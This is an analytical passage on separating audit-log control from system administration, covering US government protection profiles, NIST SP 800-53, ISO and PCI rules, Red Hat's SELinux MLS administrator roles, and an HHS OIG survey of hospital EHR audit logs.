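One person could also hold both roles, since neither profile's role requirement forbids giving the same person every role. The multilevel profile records each user's "authorized roles" in the plural, and users had to explicitly request any role they wanted to assume. A dishonest administrator who held every role could therefore switch between them whenever he liked.

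The Information Assurance Directorate was stricter about encryption than about auditing. Besides making the cryptographic administrator compulsory, the 2007 profiles required systems to protect cryptographic code from interference by the rest of the security software. The directorate expected to require a separate area of memory for this code soon, but preferred separate hardware, which would protect encryption even from "malicious parts of the kernel". Audit code remained with the other security software, so an altered kernel could still omit records, whichever role had permission to delete them.

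### Firewalls with three administrators

The US government made the audit administrator compulsory for medium-robustness firewalls. Its requirements named a Security Administrator, a Cryptographic Administrator and an Audit Administrator. Their powers had to be distinct, except that all three could read the audit trail and run the firewall's self-tests.

Only the Audit Administrator could delete stored records, and nobody could modify them. But this role was much narrower than Gligor's Auditor. The Security Administrator chose which events to record, could switch auditing off, and could set the clock that dated the records. A Security Administrator could therefore hide an action by stopping the firewall from recording it.

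The Security Administrator could also destroy old records indirectly. This role decided what the firewall did when the log was full, and one permitted setting was to overwrite the oldest entries. An administrator who chose that setting and then generated enough traffic could push out an incriminating record without permission to delete anything.

The firewall did have to record any change to which events were logged, and which Security Administrator made it. It also had to alert every administrator when the log was nearly full. An Audit Administrator who read the trail regularly could therefore notice that fewer kinds of events were being recorded or that the log was filling unusually fast. LINUS IV had also relied on administrators watching each other.

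Each account could have only one role, to limit the damage if an intruder captured one administrator's account. But a person could have several accounts and log in to each separately, so a small office could give all three accounts to its only network engineer, and the firewall would still meet the requirements.

### After the robustness levels

Around 2010 the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which oversees Common Criteria evaluations in the United States, began replacing robustness levels with a single profile for each product type. The Information Assurance Directorate's *US Government Protection Profile for General-Purpose Operating Systems in a Networked Environment* (2010) dates from this change. Its title no longer includes the word "robustness", but its page headings still contain "Basic Robustness Environments".

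The later profiles no longer include the audit administrator as a named role. NIAP's more recent operating system profiles distinguish only between administrators and ordinary users. The international profile for network devices, which now provides the base requirements for firewalls, names a single Security Administrator. Vendors may divide that administrator's work among several roles, but they don't have to.

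The network device profile requires a device to be able to send its audit records to another machine over a protected connection. Storing the records there can take the place of a separate audit administrator role on the device. But the customer has to make sure that someone other than the device's administrator runs the receiving machine, since the profile covers only the device.

### The controls in NIST SP 800-53

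NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for organisations that run computer systems. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies use it by choice or under contract. Release 5.2.0 came out in August 2025. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, sets baseline controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. A security failure would cause limited harm in a low-impact system, serious harm in a moderate-impact system, and severe or catastrophic harm in a high-impact system.

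The table covers the three controls most relevant to separating audit from system administration. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds to the basic control. Organisations adopt an enhancement only if their baseline requires it or they decide they need it.

| Control | Requirement | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5 | Identify duties that different people must perform, and set access rights to match | Moderate, high |
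| AC-6 | Give users and programs only the access their tasks need | Moderate, high |
| AU-9 | Protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion; alert named staff to violations | Low, moderate, high |
| AU-9(2) | Store records on a physically different system or component | High |
| AU-9(4) | Let only a chosen subset of privileged users manage logging | Moderate, high |
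| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting chosen audit records | None |

AC-5 comes closest to Gligor's recommendation, but only in its explanatory discussion, where NIST gives the example of ensuring that staff who administer access control do not also administer auditing. The binding text lets the organisation decide which duties to separate. An agency could assign payment approval and payment issuing to different people, leave logging out, and still satisfy the wording of AC-5.

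AC-6 applies the principle of least privilege. Two of its enhancements concern auditing, and both are in the moderate and high baselines. AC-6(1) requires explicit authorisation for access to security functions, and NIST's examples include setting which events a system records. AC-6(9) requires the system to log the use of privileged functions, which makes administrators' actions visible in the audit trail but does not specify who may delete it.

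The basic AU-9 control applies even to low-impact systems, but it protects records only from unauthorised changes. A system administrator whom the organisation has authorised to delete logs can therefore do so without violating the control. AU-9(4) addresses this by narrowing the group that may manage logging, but the organisation chooses the group. A department with ten system administrators could satisfy the wording by giving the two most senior full control of the logs, including the records of their own work.

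The protection AU-9(2) provides depends partly on how often the system transfers records, which the organisation decides. The enhancement requires the copy to be on a different machine but allows the same person to administer both, and someone with root access on both machines can delete both copies. An organisation has to combine AU-9(2) with a strict reading of AU-9(4) to keep the system administrator from accessing the stored copy.

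Dual authorization, in AU-9(5), is the strongest of these measures against a single dishonest administrator. It is also the only one in the table that no baseline includes. It covers moving and deleting records, but an administrator acting alone could still turn off recording. NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder.

For a low-impact system, no baseline control in the table requires separating audit administration from system administration. At moderate and high impact, an organisation must separate some duties and limit who manages logging, but it can choose a division that leaves a system administrator in charge of the logs. Organisations may also tailor a baseline by adding or removing controls if they document their reasons.

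### International and payment-card rules

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002, the international guide to security controls, advises that users, including those with privileged access, should not have permission to delete or deactivate logs of their own activities. This rule is narrower than requiring a separate audit role, because two system administrators could satisfy it by each controlling the log of the other's machine. The arrangement suits small organisations that cannot employ a full-time auditor, although the two administrators could collude.

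This advice is guidance, however, and organisations obtain certification against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27001, which has a much shorter requirement to produce, store, protect and analyse logs. They may also exclude a listed control if they can justify it. ISO/IEC 27002 also recommends separating conflicting duties, but accepts that small organisations may find this difficult and suggests monitoring and management supervision as alternatives.

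The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers businesses that handle card payments. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires them to log everything done by anyone with administrative access, and to record whenever the logs are stopped or paused. Businesses must protect log files from modification and promptly copy them to a central log server or to media that are hard to alter. They must also use software that raises an alert if someone changes existing log data.

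PCI DSS does not require a separate audit administrator. A business can meet the standard's logging rules with one team running both the payment systems and the log server, provided the technical protections work. The main obstacle to a dishonest member of that team may be the alert triggered by changes to existing logs, which helps only if it reaches someone outside the team.

### What evaluators and assessors check

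If a product's security target includes an audit administrator, a Common Criteria evaluator can log in as the system administrator, try to delete the audit trail and confirm that the attempt fails. Evaluators of a version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux tested separate administrative roles in this way. The certificate applies to the configuration they tested, but a customer can install the same software and give every role to one person.

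The 2007 single-level profile says that compliance with it "is not, by itself, sufficient" for a system that handles national security information. The Information Assurance Directorate left the people who approve each complete system to decide whether the protection was adequate, with the product evaluation as part of the evidence.

Assessors who apply SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 or PCI DSS visit organisations, where they read policies, interview staff and inspect settings. They can check whether anyone who administers a server can also delete its logs. Under SP 800-53, this overlap is a failure only if the organisation had decided to separate those duties.

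## Red Hat Enterprise Linux: a separate audit role built, merged and kept as an option

Red Hat Enterprise Linux is a version of Linux that Red Hat sells with support, mainly to businesses and governments. In 2006, engineers from Red Hat and IBM were preparing version 5 for a Common Criteria evaluation against profiles for systems that hold data at several classification levels. They built a separate audit administrator role and argued about its powers on a public mailing list, so the reasons Red Hat later weakened the role are well documented.

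### What root can do on an ordinary machine

Linux's version of the Posix.1e privileges, called capabilities, includes two for auditing. A program needs CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL to change the kernel's audit settings and CAP_AUDIT_WRITE to add its own messages to the audit trail. A root login normally has both, so dividing root's powers this way does not restrict a system administrator.

When someone logs in, Linux attaches the account's number to the session and keeps it there even if the person becomes root, so a reviewer can tell apart administrators who all use the root account. A program with CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL can also change this number, so root could make an action look like a colleague's. According to *auditctl(8)*, the option `--loginuid-immutable` prevents anyone from changing the number after login, although this causes problems in some containers (isolated environments for running software).

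The strongest restriction in the audit system itself is the lock described earlier, `auditctl -e 2`, which freezes the audit configuration until the machine restarts. The kernel records any attempt to change the frozen configuration. Administrators normally put the lock command on the last line of the audit rules file so that the rules load before the configuration freezes.

Root owns that file, so an administrator can remove the lock and the payroll rule, restart the machine, and restore both afterwards. CIS, a non-profit that publishes security checklists, recommends the lock for version 9. Tenable's *CIS Red Hat EL9 v1.0.0 L2 Server.audit* reproduces CIS's reasoning that users would probably notice a restart, which could alert administrators. The lock helps against an intruder who has stolen root access, but the administrator would receive the alert, and could wait for a night when the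 machine was due to restart anyway.

The lock also leaves the log files open to editing by root, because it freezes only the kernel's settings. Red Hat's *Why are audit watch rules removed when the immutable flag is set?* describes a machine that lost two rules for watching a program file even though the lock was on. The log entries for the removals carry no login number, so the kernel or a background service probably removed the rules, rather than a person at a terminal.

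### How SELinux limits root

SELinux, which the NSA originally developed, is a part of the Linux kernel that applies a second set of access rules on top of the ordinary permissions. Every running program and every file has a label, and the kernel refuses any access between labels that the loaded policy does not allow, even for root. For example, the audit log has the type `auditd_log_t`, and a system administrator's shell has the type `sysadm_t`. If no policy rule lets `sysadm_t` write to `auditd_log_t`, the kernel refuses the write, even though the ordinary permissions would allow root to make it.

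The policy also defines roles, whose names end in `_r`, and each role can run programs only with certain types. The organisation maps each Linux account to an SELinux user, which has a list of permitted roles. *Adminstrative Roles* (2006), by Daniel Walsh, who maintained the policy at Red Hat, gives the example of an SELinux user called "auditor" with an ordinary staff role and the audit role. Someone mapped to this user logs in with the staff role and can switch to the audit role with the `newrole` command, but cannot switch to the system administrator's role.

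SELinux can only take rights away, so an audit administrator still has to pass the ordinary permission checks on the audit files, which requires being root. Russell Coker, a Red Hat developer, encountered this problem when he added the audit role to the policy. He wrote in *LSPP Development Telecon 04/10/2006 Minutes* (Coker, 2006) that the system now seemed to need three separate accounts with root's user ID, one for each administrative role, and that the standard tool for adding accounts could not create them. He asked whether the project was "really on the right track with this".

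Red Hat supplies more than one SELinux policy. The default, called targeted, mainly confines network services and places almost no SELinux restrictions on a person who logs in as root. The multilevel policy, MLS, confines everyone and adds classification levels to the labels. The evaluation used MLS, and the argument over administrative roles was about that policy.

MLS has three administrative roles. According to Fedora Project Wiki's *MLS Roles*, a page from the free Linux project that Red Hat sponsors, the intended division was:

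- `sysadm_r`, the system administrator, runs all administrative programs except the audit tools and the tools that change SELinux policy.
- `secadm_r`, the security administrator, runs the SELinux tools and controls how SELinux enforces its rules.
- `auditadm_r`, the audit administrator, changes only the audit system.

The page also sets out what each administrator may relabel. The system administrator may relabel anything except SELinux and audit files, and the security administrator may relabel anything except audit files. Without this rule, an administrator who could not open the audit log could relabel it as an ordinary file and then open it.

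### Working out who could edit what

The security role came first, on 26 January 2006 according to the change log in CentOS's *selinux-policy*, the policy package from a free rebuild of Red Hat's system. It also covered auditing at that stage. In March Klaus Weidner, a participant in the evaluation project, proposed giving a third role control of the audit rules, the logs and the audit daemon (the background program that writes records to disk). He said he had no strong opinion and that the role-based access profile was too vague to help. Coker thought a separate audit role would bring more benefit with fewer drawbacks than the existing separate security role.

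The clearest demand for a separate audit role came from a user, Bruzenak, who builds systems that must follow DCID 6/3, the US intelligence community's rules for protecting its computer systems. Several officials who approve such systems had told him they would worry less about the exact powers of the other two administrators if neither could edit the audit trail. Bruzenak (2006), in *Separation between secadm and sysadm problem*, also wanted a stand-alone audit machine, run by someone not intimately familiar with the main system. Weidner had already suggested a similar setup that would send records in real time to a log server where the system administrator had no rights.

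Writing a policy that matched these intentions took months, because a small change could break a role. On 10 April an IBM tester, Thompson (2006), reported in *secadm_[rt] in 2.2.29-2 policy* that the security administrator could no longer look inside root's home directory or reach users' directories, which seemed to make the role "pretty useless". Red Hat's change log for the same day shows that the role was given the right to relabel all files.

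At the end of April Thompson found, in *Administrative Roles* (2006), that both the system administrator and the security administrator could edit the audit daemon's settings and the audit rules. None of the three roles could start or stop the daemon with the usual commands, not even the audit administrator, who was supposed to control it. Walsh called the security administrator's access a bug, but he was not sure that Red Hat could easily stop the system administrator from editing the files. Thompson asked why not. He also reported that another command Walsh had suggested for controlling the daemon had locked him out of his shell.

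By 11 May the project had agreed a division of duties, and Thompson tested it tool by tool. Only the security administrator could load a new policy or turn enforcement off, and the system administrator could no longer read the audit log. Thompson reported these results in *Adminstrative Roles* (2006) but warned that he had checked only whether each role could run each program, not whether the program gave a way round the restrictions. That is the main question for a system administrator, who has hundreds of privileged programs to choose from.

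The division did not last until release. On 8 February 2007, about five weeks before version 5 came out, *sysadm vs. secadm powers* (Kiwi, 2007) listed what each role could do now that the system administrator had what Kiwi jokingly called superhuman powers. Kiwi, who also worked at IBM, asked whether the results were expected and whether they conformed to the system under evaluation. The table compares them with the agreement of the previous May.

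| Power | Roles that should have it, May 2006 | Roles that had it, February 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the audit log | Audit, security | System, security |
| Write to the audit log | Audit | System |
| Run auditctl | Audit | Audit |
| Start and stop the audit daemon | Audit, system | Audit, system |

So the system administrator could rewrite the log, while the audit administrator could not even read it. The audit administrator's lack of access may have been a temporary fault, since Red Hat was still changing the policy, but the system administrator's new power was deliberate.

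### Why Red Hat merged the roles

The first argument for merging was convenience. Under strict separation, the system administrator creates a new employee's Linux account, and the security administrator then maps it to an SELinux user with the right roles and levels. Walsh predicted in May 2006 that this would be "a royal pain" and suggested an optional setting to relax it. A sole administrator would have to switch roles for every new account, and a site with two administrators would need both at work.

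The developers also had trouble defining a security administrator. On 16 May 2006 Walsh proposed merging that role into the system administrator and keeping only the audit role separate. Steve Grubb, who wrote the Linux audit tools, agreed. He thought the security role had been created to keep control of auditing away from the system administrator, and that its name had confused people into asking for an audit role as well.

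Their plan would have done little to separate the audit role in practice. Anyone who can load SELinux policy can load one that lets him edit the audit log, and anyone who can turn enforcement off doesn't need a new policy. In Gligor's terms, the security administrator dominates the audit administrator, and so does a system administrator who has the security role's powers, whatever rules the policy sets for the audit files.

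Bruzenak objected because he had matched the three roles to three jobs that the intelligence rules required. He explained in *Latest diffs in policy* (2006) that if Red Hat merged two of the roles, he might have to change the evaluated system so much that the certificate would lose its value to him.

Stephen Smalley, an SELinux developer at the NSA, suggested keeping the security role but adding a setting that let sites combine it with the system administrator's. Less encouragingly for Bruzenak, he wrote that people who asked for separate roles mostly seemed to want the two kinds of work kept apart, and did not necessarily expect this to stop a malicious system administrator. Smalley (2006) argued in *Latest diffs in policy* that a policy could stop such an administrator only by taking away nearly all of his powers, which would leave him "just an operator". Gligor had the same problem with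 his System Programmer in 1989 and dealt with it by removing the role while the machine was in service, but a commercial Linux server needs patches and repairs too often for that.

Red Hat went further than Walsh's proposal. According to Knippers (2011), in *MLS policy roles are more separate than with RHEL5*, Red Hat gave the system administrator all the privileges of both other roles before version 5 shipped. She explained that strict separation had made tasks such as adding users difficult, and that the line between system and security administration seemed arbitrary, since a system administrator could change the type in a file's label but not its classification level.

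In Knippers's account, the system administrator can also run auditctl, which he still could not do in Kiwi's list. Red Hat may have added that right in the last few weeks, or Knippers may have simplified. The difference hardly matters for the audit trail, because an administrator who can stop the daemon and rewrite the log can hide what he did without auditctl.

### Bug 692296

Red Hat released version 6 in late 2010 with a newer policy that brought back the strict separation. Knippers reported this as a bug on 31 March 2011 and asked Red Hat to weaken the separation by restoring the version 5 roles. She linked her report to a discussion on a mailing list for the Common Criteria evaluation of version 6, the same kind of project that had created the separation.

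Walsh answered within a day with a three-part policy module for her to try. It gave the system administrator the security role's powers but not the audit role's. Miroslav Grepl, the Red Hat developer assigned to the bug, then sent a longer module that added rights to manage the audit log and its settings, and to run auditctl. Knippers tried the longer module briefly and it worked.

But Grepl did not want to make it the default, and on 6 April he closed the bug as WONTFIX. He agreed that version 5 had allowed all this, but he thought version 6 should keep the three roles apart and people should use newrole to move between them. A person authorised for all three roles could still do everything, but would have to choose the audit role first.

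Leaving the choice to customers was technically difficult. SELinux policies can contain booleans, which are switches that an administrator can flip without rebuilding the policy. On 5 April, Grepl added a boolean for letting the system administrator manage security, according to the package change log that Oracle publishes with its rebuild of version 6. Two days later he explained in the bug report that most of the necessary rules could not go inside a boolean. Red Hat therefore had to grant the powers either to all system administrators on MLS machines or to none.

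Knippers asked for more discussion. She said she was less concerned with ease of use than with change, since the new policy would probably break existing practice for a customer who relied on the version 5 policy. She suggested that if Red Hat would not restore the default, it could at least offer an optional module.

Walsh sided with her. He wanted the system administrator to be able to do everything an administrator can do, with weaker roles available to those who wanted them. He pointed out that the security and audit roles would still exist, so a site could give someone the audit role and nothing else. A site that wanted a limited system administrator could write its own role, which he described as vastly easier in version 6 than in version 5, though still not easy. He also saw no good enough reason to break what version 5 customers had.

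Eduard Benes, another participant, supported strict separation, though he admitted that it made testing "really painful". People had told him several times that MLS wasn't supposed to be user friendly. Grepl relented the next day. His first draft applied the change everywhere except under MLS, the policy Knippers was asking about, and Walsh had him remove the exception. Red Hat released the merged roles in an update on 19 May 2011.

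Compatibility is a strong argument for a company that promises its customers stable systems, and nobody in the thread identified a customer who needed the strict roles. In the public comments, participants discussed broken habits, testing and the limits of booleans, but none of them mentioned the audit trail's purpose or asked whether a system administrator should be able to delete the record of his own work. Bruzenak had raised that question five years earlier on a different list.

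Walsh is right that the other roles survived, and under the merged policy an audit administrator cannot administer the system. However, the system administrator can do the audit administrator's job. The Orange Book's B2 rule likewise restricted the Operator but not the Administrator.

### The option in version 10

Red Hat later moved the disputed rules into their own policy module, `sysadm_secadm`, which a site can disable. This resembles the optional module Knippers had suggested, but with the opposite default, so the roles are merged unless a site disables the module.

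This is still true in version 10, where Red Hat's *Confined administrator roles in SELinux* describes the system administrator role as having all the capabilities of the other listed roles, including the audit role, and more. The list also includes a log administrator role, `logadm_r`, which can manage both ordinary logs and the audit system's files. A site that wants only its auditor to have access to the audit trail also has to control who gets `logadm_r`.

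Red Hat's *Separating system administration from security administration in MLS* tells the organisation to assign a person to the security role, check that this person can log in, and then run `semodule -d sysadm_secadm`. The login check comes first because disabling the module stops the system administrator from changing the policy. If nobody can log in as security administrator after that, the site may be unable to change its SELinux policy again. In the last step, the system administrator tries to re-enable the module and gets a "Permission denied" error.

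Disabling the module probably also removes the system administrator's audit powers. A reader could easily miss this, because the instructions cover only the separation of security administration and none of the final checks involves auditing. In a March 2014 exchange about the version 6 policy, Philipp (2014) reported that disabling the module also stopped the system administrator from opening the audit log, a side effect he did not want. He quoted the four lines of the module's source code responsible, which let the system administrator manage the audit log and settings, run auditctl and connect to the logging service. Grepl had listed the same four in his 2011 draft.

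In policy source code from CentOS, the module's other main component, the set of security administrator rights, only lets its holder read the audit log and configuration. The power to change them came from the four extra lines, and disabling the module removes both the read access and the power to make changes. This evidence is about older versions, so a site that relies on the separation in version 10 should test it by logging in as the system administrator and trying to run auditctl and open the log.

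Disabling the module does not prevent role switching either. ManKier's *auditadm_selinux*, a manual page for the audit role, lists the system administrator's role among those from which a person may switch to it. The switch succeeds only if the person's SELinux user also has the audit role, so the organisation has to check which roles each SELinux user has. An administrator whose SELinux user has all three roles can still switch.

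Very few machines are likely to use any of this. The installation script in the CentOS package sets new systems to the targeted policy, and MLS comes in a separate package that an administrator has to install and select. The developers' discussions include no count of MLS users. Even Knippers, who was arguing on behalf of such customers, used the phrase "if anyone is actually using the RHEL5 MLS policy". Bruzenak's work suggests that MLS users are mostly in defence and intelligence, where an outside official can insist on it.

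### One attempt under three policies

Suppose an administrator wants to open the payroll file without the access being logged, and first uses auditctl to delete the rule that logs it.

Under the default targeted policy, the administrator is root and SELinux does not restrict his shell. When he uses auditctl to delete an audit rule, the kernel checks that the process has CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL and deletes the rule. It also logs the deletion, but he can remove that line with a text editor. If the configuration were locked with `-e 2`, the kernel would reject the command and log the attempt. He would then have to edit the rules file, restart the machine, and remove the record of the failed attempt from the log.

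Under MLS with the merged roles, his user number is still root's, but his shell has the type `sysadm_t`. When he starts auditctl, the kernel checks the policy as well as his ordinary permissions. One of the four audit lines allows `sysadm_t` to run auditctl, which then runs in its own type with the audit capability, so the deletion succeeds. Another line lets him edit the log, so he can remove the record of the deletion as before. For this administrator, the merged policy gives the same result as no restriction, even if the organisation also employs an audit administrator.

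With the module disabled and the audit role missing from his list, the same command fails because no rule lets his shell use auditctl to change the audit settings. The kernel normally records the refusal in a log that he can neither read nor change. He cannot edit the rules file because it has an audit label that his role cannot write to, and he cannot relabel it. Only the security role can turn off SELinux enforcement or re-enable the module. He can open the payroll file if its permissions and level allow, but the auditor will see that he did.

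The system administrator still has other ways around the separation, though they take more work. The duties agreed in 2006 let him stop the audit daemon. The kernel would keep producing records, but it would send them to the ordinary system log, which he manages. He also manages Linux accounts, so he may be able to reset the audit administrator's password and log in with the new one. Gligor's design and the medium-robustness profiles have the same weakness. Weidner's original division also gave him package management, so he could install a kernel that doesn't enforce the policy, or change the start-up settings so that the existing kernel starts with SELinux off.

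Philipp found a shorter route on his own machine. After he disabled the module, the system administrator could still write to SELinux's configuration files, including one that determines whether the kernel enforces any policy after the next restart. Walsh replied that Fedora's newer policy protected those files better. Red Hat builds its later versions from Fedora, so version 10 may well include that protection.

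Walsh also told Philipp that this approach would not stop an "evil admin". He thought it was backwards to start with a role that had nearly all powers and remove them one at a time, and better to start from nothing and "define what an admin can do". Philipp said he knew that such an administrator could not be stopped completely, but he wanted to make the attack more difficult. Strict separation does that. Under the merged policy, an administrator can delete an audit rule with one command. Under strict separation, the administrator has to reset a colleague's password, replace a kernel or restart the machine, and each of these gives other people a chance to notice.

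## A survey of US hospitals: who could delete or disable the record log

Red Hat's developers argued about separate audit roles without knowing how many customers used them. *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013) has some figures for American hospitals. The report comes from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which investigates fraud and waste in the department's programmes. Hospital staff use an electronic health record (EHR) system to write and read patients' notes, prescriptions and test results. Its audit log shows who opened or changed a patient's record, and when.

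The Inspector General was concerned about false billing. Between 2011 and 2013 the federal government paid $13.5 billion to doctors and hospitals that adopted these systems, and experts had warned that the software could make fraud easier. For example, a doctor can paste an old examination into today's notes, and the longer record supports a larger bill to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. An audit log can expose this if it records where the text came from. But the hospital may profit from the larger bill, and it usually employs or contracts the system administrator who could remove the evidence.

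### How the survey worked

HHS OIG based its survey questions on earlier advice. In 2006 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the health department that sets standards for this software, hired a research organisation called RTI International to recommend safeguards against fraud. RTI made 14 recommendations, which break down into 60 detailed criteria, a third of which concern audit logs. HHS OIG asked hospitals about many of these criteria but left out some that changes in technology had made less relevant.

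HHS OIG sent an online questionnaire between October 2012 and January 2013 to 864 hospitals that had received Medicare payments by March 2012 for adopting certified systems. It reported a response rate of 95%. An appendix instead lists 832 responses and 45 non-responses, which add up to 877, the number of hospitals on the original list. The difference is too small to affect the findings.

Staff from the Inspector General's office had already visited eight hospitals in August and September 2012, where they interviewed employees and watched demonstrations of the software. They also interviewed four of its vendors. They had picked five that together supplied at least half the market, then dropped one that made software only for its own health care facilities.

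### What the hospitals answered

| Answer about the hospital's audit log | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| The log stays on at all times | 96% |
| The hospital can delete the log | 44% |
| The hospital can disable the log | 33% |
| The hospital can edit the log | 11% |
| The log records each time a user disables it | 61% |
| The hospital keeps log data indefinitely | 67% |
| The hospital analyses log data | 95% |

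Hospitals that could delete their logs reported limiting this power to certain users, such as system administrators. They reported similar limits on disabling and editing the logs, except that some reserved those powers for the software vendor.

The 96% and the 33% are compatible, because a hospital may be able to disable its log without ever doing so. But the 96% is weaker evidence than it looks, since whoever filled in the questionnaire might not have known if an administrator had briefly turned the log off, especially at a hospital whose log did not record being disabled.

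A hospital whose log cannot be turned off has no shutdown to record and may have answered no, so the 61% does not establish that four in ten hospitals could have their log disabled without a record. HHS OIG did not report how answers about whether the log could be disabled overlapped with answers about whether disabling it was recorded. The percentages are equally consistent with every hospital that could disable its log also recording the fact and with none doing so.

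Several hospitals reported that they freed storage by copying old audit logs to an archive and then deleting them from their servers, which also made the systems run faster. An administrator who deletes an archived record hides nothing, provided he cannot alter or delete the archived copy. The 44% includes hospitals like these as well as any where deletion would destroy the only copy.

The hospitals reported these answers themselves, and HHS OIG did not independently verify them. Nobody logged in as a system administrator and tried to delete a record, as an evaluator would under the Common Criteria. The survey also covers only US hospitals that adopted certified systems early enough to receive payment by March 2012, so its percentages should not be used as estimates for hospitals today.

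### Why limiting the switch to administrators was enough

RTI recommended that hospitals allow only certain people, "such as system administrators", to disable the log. A hospital where only system administrators could turn it off therefore followed this advice. The advice makes sense if the aim is to monitor doctors and nurses, who write the notes that support a bill, because a doctor who pads a note cannot then stop the system from recording the change.

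It does not stop an administrator who wants to read a celebrity's test results from turning the log off, opening the record and turning the log on again. If the log notes the interruption, a reviewer can see the gap and perhaps who caused it, but not which record the administrator opened. Separation of duty would give the ability to turn off the log to someone who could not change the system or open patients' records, whereas RTI's wording gives it to the person with the widest access to the system.

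RTI was stricter about deletion, recommending that no user be able to delete the log's contents, so that investigators could always consult them. The 44% of hospitals that could delete their logs did not meet this recommendation, even if they allowed only administrators to do so. HHS OIG warned that hospitals' control over their logs might conflict with using them against fraud.

One of the 14 recommendations calls for an "auditor" class of user, but the role differs from that of Gligor's Auditor. RTI's auditor would have read-only access to patients' records, which helps someone check a bill against the treatment. The recommendation did not give the auditor control of the audit log. ONC's certification criteria at the time did not specifically require even this limited role.

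### The vendors' account

All four vendors said nobody could disable the audit logs in their products, but a third of the hospitals said they could disable theirs. HHS OIG reported both answers without establishing which was right.

Some of the hospitals may have bought from other vendors, since the four did not supply the whole market. Others may have misunderstood their own software; the vendors said hospitals did not commonly ask for extra training on audit logs. The hospitals and vendors may also have meant different things by "disable". One vendor said that a programmer could disable the log and that any software programmer could delete it. Even if a product's screens offer no way to turn off the log, someone with deeper access may still be able to change the files and program code it depends on.

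If that is the explanation, the survey probably understates how many hospitals had someone who could delete or disable the log. A respondent who found no delete button would have answered no, although a database administrator might have been able to remove the same records with other tools. Gligor's System Programmer posed the same problem.

### Who read the logs

Nearly half the hospitals (46%) analysed their logs monthly, and another 26% did so when they saw a need. All eight hospitals that the Inspector General's staff visited used the logs to look for breaches of privacy, such as an employee opening the record of a celebrity, a relative or a colleague. None used them to look for fraud, such as duplicate claims or inflated bills. The vendors confirmed that their customers used the logs to comply with HIPAA, the federal law that protects patients' health information.

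Hospitals blamed a shortage of staff, poor training, missing user guides and an inability to interpret the data. These obstacles are real, but a hospital also has less reason to look for inflated bills, which bring it money, than for privacy breaches, which could bring it a penalty. Appointing a separate audit administrator would not remove this conflict of interest, because the audit and system administrators would still answer to the same management.

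Outsiders were in a poor position to do the work instead. Most hospitals (86%) gave some outside organisations or people access to their records, including insurers and auditors in some cases, but 96% did not let outsiders see the audit logs. An insurer's reviewer might be able to read a suspicious note but not find out when someone had written it or whether it was a copy.

### What the Inspector General recommended

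Danielle Fletcher, who led the study, said in *Fraud Safeguards in Electronic Health Records*, an HHS OIG podcast about the findings, that deleting or disabling logs makes fraud harder to prevent and detect. She said providers should keep their logs turned on at all times. To bring this about, the report suggested that either ONC require certified software to keep the log running whenever anyone could view or update records, or the agency that runs Medicare make an uninterrupted log a condition of its payments to hospitals.

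None of the report's recommendations addressed who could delete the log. HHS OIG may have thought a newer federal rule had solved the problem, since an appendix notes that certified systems must have logs that users cannot alter or delete. The surveyed hospitals only had to meet the earlier 2011 criteria.

ONC agreed with the recommendation and promised to propose a change to its criteria. It said it had no legal authority over what a hospital did with the software after certification, including modifying it. It was also unsure how to test the requirement. A tester can confirm that a log works during a test, but it is much harder to show that the log will keep working in every circumstance.

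### The federal certification rules

Hospitals need software certified by ONC to take part in a Medicare programme that affects what they are paid. ONC's *2014 Edition* quotes the rule ONC issued in September 2012, which hospitals' systems had to meet from October 2013. The rule required the log to be on by default and impossible for anyone to change, overwrite or delete. Systems had to let only an identified set of users turn recording on and off, and ONC gave "system administrator" as the example.

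The later version, in ONC's *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024), keeps that approach. If a product allows anyone to disable the log, it must restrict the ability to "a limited set of users". The rule doesn't require a separate audit role or that these users lack other powers, so a vendor can let every system administrator disable the log and still comply. Even NIST's AU-9(4) limits the management of audit logging to a subset of privileged users.

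The criterion does close one of the gaps found in the 2012 survey. If a product's log can be disabled, the software must record when someone turns the log on or off, with the date and time taken from a synchronised clock. *Auditable events and tamper resistance*, ONC's guide to the criterion, adds that the log must capture changes to users' privileges, including new accounts and switches between roles. An administrator who gives himself another role should therefore leave a record. Investigators must also be able to reconstruct the sequence of changes to a patient's chart.

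ONC also has a shorter criterion, in *Auditing actions on health information* (2024), which has the same rule about a limited set of users but omits the separate requirement to record when the log is turned on or off.

The log is less protected against deletion than the word "immutable" suggests. Under the 2024 text, it must not be capable of being changed, overwritten or deleted "by the technology". On its face, this covers the certified product but not the underlying database or operating system, where an administrator may have other tools for altering the log. ONC addresses that possibility by requiring the product to be able to detect whether someone has altered the log.

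ONC's guidance discusses hashing as a way to detect changes to the log. A hashing algorithm computes a short value from the log's contents, and if someone later changes a line, the new value will not match the old one. Like Anderson's check against a reference copy, hashing fails if the administrator can also replace the stored value.

No laboratory has to test any of this. Since September 2017, developers have attested to the certification body that their product meets the audit-log criterion, and the body verifies that they have done so. The certificate therefore relies on self-reporting by an interested party, as the 2012 survey did. The 2024 criterion still permits a product whose log an authorised user can switch off, more than ten years after ONC agreed that logs should always run.

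### The attempt to remove the rules

In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop even these requirements, as part of a deregulation plan that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview Presentation* (2026) lists the criteria on tamper-resistant logs and audit reports among those that would end as soon as the final rule took effect.

The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments. According to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), the American Hospital Association objected to the removal of all 13 privacy and security criteria, arguing that it could shift risk and cost from software developers to hospitals. The association was defending hospitals as customers, who would have had to check and negotiate for themselves the protections that certification had previously required.

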